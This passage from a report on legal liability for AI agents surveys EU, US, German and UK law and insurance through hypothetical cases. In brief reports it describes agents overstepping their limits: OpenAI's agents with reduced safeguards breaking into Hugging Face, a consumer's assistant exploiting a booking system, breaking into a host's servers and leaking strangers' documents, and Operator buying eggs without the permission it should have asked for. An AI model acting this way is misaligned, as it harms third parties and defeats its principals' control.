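By contrast, the roles were clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it could not say that a customer had misused the model. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports. OpenAI then said that the models were its own and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. Like Z, Hugging Face could not use the PLD, but it would know whom to sue.

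The last kind of gap arises when harm occurs even though everyone took care, as IMDA's group feared in Alice's case. Better evidence would not help Z, since it would only confirm that nobody was at fault. The PLD fills this gap only in part, because it could compensate the resident for her injured wrist but not Z for its lost income, even though the same agent action caused both.

### Blame for the nearest human

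When the law doesn't make clear who is responsible, people may still blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI and gives the crash of Air France flight 447 and a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car as examples. It warns that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility.

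Experiments on blame offer some support for this. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system. About 36% gave the system some of the blame in at least one case. They then had to divide the fault again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

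Three participants had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's 15% to the company. Another spread it among the other three in proportion to their shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%, a smaller share for the company than if nobody had blamed the AI at all. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she would receive at most $75,000 under that last division, instead of $90,000.

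Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 27% moved more blame to the victim or user than scaling up the other shares would have. This is a better measure of misplaced blame than the 73% in which the company did not take over all of the AI's share, which exaggerates the problem by including people who only scaled up the other shares. Even the lower figure matters to a victim in an American state that refuses compensation to anyone even slightly at fault.

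Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar tendency. In four experiments, a total of about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with a loan. They held a human employee more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the employee. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers did not preregister their plan of analysis before the experiments, and participants judged an imaginary colleague without having to make anyone pay.

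*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could reject the software's suggestions, but the bank staff often had to explain to customers an automated loan decision that they could not reject themselves. The paper calls this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker answers for a decision the system made. A recruiter who has to sign a ranking she cannot question would be in the same position, though sixteen interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

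Management advice can make this worse. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes advice from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group to name a human accountable for every decision and also hold the developers and the deploying company responsible. A company can name a person more easily than it can agree with its suppliers on shares of responsibility. The AI Act offers some protection by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to give their supervisors the authority and support to do the job, but a supervisor who has to approve forty rankings before lunch can't exercise that authority in practice.

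An employee who takes the blame may lose her job or her reputation, but she usually does not pay the victim, since the employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work. Alice has no employer to pay in her place, and Y's terms already make her responsible, so a consumer may take the blame and have to pay as well. But the nearest person can deserve some of the blame. If Andrew knew that his assistant had already exploited the booking system, he was careless to send it back there without limits.

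### Losses that stay where they fall

IMDA's group left open whether the law should make someone else pay for a loss that no one could have foreseen. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court judge, argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that whoever suffers an accidental loss should bear it unless there is a clear benefit in shifting it to someone else, because courts are slow and expensive. Making Y pay Z would shift the cost of the downtime without undoing it, and lawyers would take part of the money.

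This is surely right for the waiting list in Australia, where a lawsuit would cost far more than a place in a fitness class. It's also reasonable for Z. A cloud host loses service for many reasons, knows what an hour of downtime costs, and can insure itself and spread the expense over its customers. Y would find it harder to insure against harm to every stranger its assistant might affect.

However, if Y never pays for such accidents, it has little reason to ask whether the assistant should have so much freedom. A negligence rule doesn't give Y that reason if a court finds that Y was careful, as we would expect from Shavell's distinction between care and activity.

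The group suggested considering how clearly the suppliers had warned of the risk, who benefits from the agent, whether relying on it was reasonable, and what insurance exists. In Alice's case, Y's warning was too general to act on. Y earned money from the assistant and Alice hoped to get her class. The customers whose documents leaked gained nothing and had never heard of the assistant, so they have the best argument for compensation. Z has a weaker one, especially if it is insured. Its insurer might pay and then sue Y to recover the money, and the court would still have to decide whether Y had been careful enough.

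## Rules that connect advance duties to compensation

After Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers, a regulator could have fined a company that had broken its duties, but the fine would not have paid for Z's downtime. Some rules connect these duties to compensation by letting a victim use a broken duty as proof, protecting companies that kept their duties, or making someone pay the victim at once and letting them recover the money later.

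### A broken safety rule as proof of a defect

Suppose a town's water company uses an AI agent as a safety component to control the valves in its mains. The AI Act classes this use as high-risk, so the provider must make the agent robust. The provider never tests how the agent responds to a failed sensor. When a sensor fails, the agent opens the wrong valve and floods a printing works and a basement flat.

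Under Article 10(2)(b) of the European Union's PLD, the flat owner can rely on the missing test. If she shows that the provider broke a mandatory product safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume that the agent was defective. She still has to prove her damage and that the defect caused it, though the PLD's presumption about typical damage should help her prove causation. The provider can rebut the presumption of a defect, for example by showing that the agent handles the same sensor failure safely.

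Because the breached duty must relate to the type of damage, most paperwork duties don't count. For example, if the provider forgot to register the agent with the national authorities, that would not suggest that the agent was unsafe. A breach by the water company would not help the claimant under the PLD either, because the directive does not cover deployers.

This presumption will help fewer victims of AI agents than it seems to. The agents that the AI Act regulates most heavily often cause losses that the PLD does not cover, such as an unfair rejection by a recruitment agent. The office-block pump agent can cause damage that the PLD covers, but it is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act's robustness rules would not apply to its provider. Other safety laws may fill part of this gap. For instance, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected devices and their software,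 and most of these requirements apply from December 2027.

A provider that obeys every rule can still be liable. Article 11(1)(d) excuses a company only if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. If a regulation required the agent to open a valve above a certain pressure, and opening it caused the flood, the provider would have a defence. Passing the conformity assessment would not be enough to give it one.

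### Broken statutes in American and German law

The United States has a similar rule for negligence claims, called negligence *per se*. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that breaking the law on lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, so there was no need to decide whether a careful driver would have used them. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of carelessness, while California presumes carelessness but lets the defendant rebut it.

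The victim must belong to the group the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874) illustrates the second condition. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost his claim because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on the ship.

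People harmed by AI agents in the United States have few statutes to rely on. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, lets only the state's attorney general sue for its penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can bring their own claims. New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no private right to sue. Illinois's similar law probably does the same.

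A court can sometimes use a statute as the standard of care in a negligence case even if the statute gives victims no right to sue. But a court would be unlikely to use SB 53 this way for a flooded printing works, because the law is about catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The safety frameworks that developers must publish may be more useful to a victim. If a developer said it would run a certain test and then skipped it, the victim can point to a specific failure.

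German law goes further for some victims. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law that is intended to protect others. That law must be meant to protect this kind of victim from this kind of loss, caused in this way. The victim may then be able to recover purely financial losses, which the general rule in section 823(1) does not cover. Section 823(2) can also apply to a deployer.

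German courts have already used EU product rules in this way. After the diesel emissions scandal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the rules on approving cars also protect individual buyers, although those rules, like the AI Act, do not mention compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers of cars with illegal emissions software to claim between 5% and 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been careless.

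No German court has settled which articles of the AI Act are protective laws. The duties on data quality and human oversight are good candidates because they exist largely to protect people like the rejected applicant. The duty to register a system is a poor candidate. If Alice's assistant is not high-risk, Z would have to find some other duty that Y had broken.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

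The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given the EU a common rule for claims like these. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explains that it covered claims by any type of victim, for any damage that national law recognised, based on the fault of any provider, developer or user. The printing works, which gets nothing under the PLD, could have used it.

The directive dealt with proof and would not have changed what counts as fault. Suppose the water company had loaded an out-of-date map of its pipes into the agent. Under the 2024 version, a text from the Council of the European Union, the printing works could first ask the company and the provider for evidence about the agent. If they refused, a court could order them to disclose it, even before the printing works had decided whom to sue. During a lawsuit, the court could also order disclosure from providers and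 deployers that were not defendants, if the defendant could not supply the evidence. The PLD's disclosure rule, by contrast, applies only to the parties to the case.

If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Causation may also be hard to prove. The printing works can show that the map was wrong and that the agent's command caused the flood, but perhaps not that the map led to the command. The court would presume that link if it was reasonably likely. The water company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the agent gave the same command with the correct map.

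The presumption depended on who the defendant was and what kind of system it had supplied or used.

| Defendant | When a court would presume the link between fault and output |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | It broke the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or failed to correct the system |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | It ignored the instructions, supplied unsuitable input data, or failed to monitor or suspend the system |
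| Provider or deployer of any other system | It broke a duty meant to prevent that damage, and the link was excessively difficult to prove |
| Private user | She materially interfered with how the system operated, or failed to set conditions that she was required and able to set |

In each case, it also had to be reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the victim could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

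This presumption probably would not have applied to Alice, because she only switched on her assistant and gave it sensible instructions. A company that let people approve the agent's actions might also have avoided it. According to a recital, the directive did not need to cover damage that followed from a human decision if the AI system had only given advice. That makes sense for a doctor who considers a diagnosis and rejects it. But if a technician approves forty valve commands a day, his approval might have put the printing works' claim outside the directive, even though the cause would have been just as hard to prove.

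The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October. The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had already looked doubtful.

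In support of the withdrawal, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*), and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that it would have led to different rules across the member states (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, objected that the Commission had chosen "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" (quoted by Wiggin). A study for Parliament had suggested a broader regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

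Virkkunen's argument is a weak defence of having no law. The directive would have let countries be more generous to victims, so some differences would have remained, but without it each country keeps its own rules on proof. The argument better supports the regulation that Parliament's study proposed. The claim that the directive was premature is more persuasive, because many of the duties behind the presumptions will not apply until December 2027, and nobody yet knows how well the PLD will work. The claim that the directive was unnecessary is wrong for a business with €1,000,000 of ruined machines, because the PLD will never help that business.

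### Compliance as a defence

A law can also reward companies for complying. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If a company met the Act's detailed requirements, such as impact assessments and notices, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed its own breach through testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

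Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. They did not affect a rejected applicant's discrimination claim, and the applicant could not sue for a breach of the Act itself. Compliance could therefore protect a company from a penalty but not from damages.

Colorado has since replaced the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), or SB 189, drops the general duty of care and the presumption. It states twice that compliance is no defence to a breach of other laws. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties on documents, notices and human review, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to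 correct a breach before suing.

SB 189 still helps people who sue under existing discrimination law. Suppose the recruitment agent rejects a Colorado applicant because of her age. The court must divide the fault between the employer and the agent's developer according to its findings, such as 40% for the employer and 60% for the developer. A contract term requiring the employer to reimburse the developer for its 60% would be void, so the developer cannot use its bargaining power to avoid paying for its own discrimination, although it can still buy insurance.

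The developer is liable under these rules only if the employer used the agent in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. An employer that let a general office agent choose whom to interview might have to bear the loss alone. A supplier that did not know its component was part of a hiring system does not count as a developer, so the law might not cover the service that checks certificates.

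The most useful part of SB 189 for a victim may be a disclosure rule. If an employer's decision goes against her, the employer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for more information, including the system's name, version and developer. With that information, she knows whom she might sue. Developers and deployers must also keep records of their compliance for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the AI Act. But the law covers only certain decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, so it would not help the owner of a flooded flat.

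In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a much stronger defence. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would protect an AI developer from civil claims over errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a description of how it trained and tested the product. It would also have to explain the product's known failures to professionals. It could withhold trade secrets from the published instructions only if they were unrelated to safety. The bill would override state liability law but would not protect a developer that was reckless, committed fraud or deliberately did wrong.

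The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis presented this as a way to encourage safer products while keeping professionals responsible for their advice. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" that rewards companies for being open about their products, and ordinary liability a "stick". That openness could help a doctor learn when to distrust an agent.

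But a developer's immunity can leave an injured patient without compensation. Suppose an agent recommends the wrong dose because its developer was careless with the training data. The doctor checks the dose as well as any competent doctor would, but misses the error. Because she was not negligent and the developer is immune, neither owes the patient damages.

The bill also requires a developer to disclose a serious new type of failure within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that misses this deadline loses its immunity for harm that the delay causes. Like other reporting duties, this duty gives the developer little reason to look for unknown failures. A presumption of reasonable care would be a better reward than immunity, because a patient could still win by proving that the developer was careless.

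AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action on it since its introduction in June 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

### Pay the victim first

EU data-protection law ties compensation to roles defined in advance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 82 lets a person claim compensation if either breaks the regulation and causes damage. A controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing in which it is involved. A processor is liable only if it breaks a duty the regulation places on processors or ignores the controller's lawful instructions.

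A company can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the damage. If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them without waiting for them to agree on their shares.

This could help Z's customers, whose documents leaked. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, although the break-in alone did not prove it was inadequate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Earlier that year, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the court had ruled that a breach of the regulation does not give a right to compensation unless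 it causes damage.

Z had industry-standard security, so it might be able to prove that it was not responsible. Its customers would then have to turn to Y, the assistant's provider. Y might claim that it was only a processor acting for Alice. But a processor that decides for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller, and nothing in Alice's instructions called for opening strangers' documents. It is unclear whether what Y's software did counts as Y's decision. Article 82 would not compensate Z for its downtime, because downtime is not damage to a person from misuse of their data.

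Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has an even simpler rule for victims. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim for injury and most property damage, and the victim does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the car's owner failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian but can recover the money from the owner.

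The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, adds roles that are assigned in advance. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives itself and must have the money to meet that responsibility. A "user-in-charge" sits ready to take over and has immunity from many driving offences while the car drives itself. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys without a user-in-charge. Each party therefore has its own duties, while the victim can still claim compensation from a single source.

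Much of this depends on features of cars that AI agents lack. A car has a number plate, a registered keeper and compulsory insurance, and it does most of its damage on roads. An office agent may both write letters and move money, and it may start other agents on servers in another country. If a law required "the agent's insurer" to pay, the victim would often be unable to find one.

The rule could work where an agent has to go through a system that can refuse it access. A building's control system could reject commands from any agent without an identified deployer and an insurance policy, much as Weinstock's bank would turn away an agent without a collar. The system's operator could then tell the flat owner which insurer to contact.

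A reimbursement scheme for payments is another possibility. In the UK, banks must reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This scheme covers fraud, but a similar one could cover agents' mistakes. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although it was supposed to ask first. Nobody would sue over that sum, so a quick refund would be the only realistic remedy. The new scheme would need an excess or some other limit, so that users still had a reason to supervise their agents.

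Haykel uses "net" to mean a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Article 8(5) of the PLD permits something similar as a last resort. If a victim cannot get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or nobody is liable under the directive, a member state may pay her from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. Member states do not have to set up such a scheme, and it would cover only the kinds of damage that the PLD covers.

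### What insurance covers

A company that uses an AI agent may already have some protection under ordinary insurance policies. General liability insurance usually covers injury and property damage, so it might pay for a flood. Cyber insurance is more relevant to a hack or data leak, and professional liability insurance is more relevant to a customer's financial loss from faulty software. Many older policies do not mention AI, so the company and its insurer are left to argue about whether the policy covers harm the agent causes.

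Insurers have begun to remove the doubt by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Its definition covers systems that learn from data and create text or code, as the models inside most agents do. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. A property manager could therefore renew a policy without noticing that it no longer covers the pump agent.

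Specialist insurance policies fill part of the gap. In 2025, Armilla began selling insurance through the Lloyd's market for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help the owner of the garden wall, because an agent that confuses two addresses may be performing as well as it did in tests.

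Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written a safety standard for agents and combines audits against it with insurance. This connects a duty to compensation without legislation. A company follows the standard to get insurance, which pays if the agent still does harm. But the insurer chooses the standard and will focus on the losses it has agreed to pay.

Compulsory insurance could also change the behaviour of companies that could not pay for an accident themselves. If the manager of the office block were strictly liable for floods, a premium that fell once it hired the technician would have the same effect as Shavell's tax on expected harm, with the insurer instead of the government estimating the risk. This works only if the insurer checks that the technician exists and adjusts the premium accordingly.

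Setting the premium is the main difficulty. Motor insurers have decades of accident records, but an agent may change with every update to its model. Many accidents may also happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings, each with a 3% annual chance of a €1 million flood. If the floods are independent, it can expect about 30 a year, costing €30 million, and will rarely see more than 41. If all the buildings use the same model and there is a 3% annual chance of an update that floods them all, the average cost is still €30 million a year, but a bad year costs €1 billion.

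If the law required insurance, insurers might charge prices that only large companies can afford, or refuse cover. Small system providers would then have to leave the market even if their agents were safe. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive took a cautious approach, under which the Commission would have reviewed after five years whether insurance and strict liability were needed.

Compulsory insurance is therefore easiest to justify for agents that control dangerous equipment or large sums of other people's money. The harm these agents could cause is easier to estimate, and the companies that grant them access can check for a policy. Lawmakers could begin with a fixed minimum, as they do for cars, and leave the rest to ordinary liability.

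Insurance alone would not have helped Z, however large the policy, because a liability insurer pays only what the insured company legally owes. If Y was careful, it may owe Z nothing. The British rule for cars avoids this problem because Parliament made the insurer itself liable for the accident.
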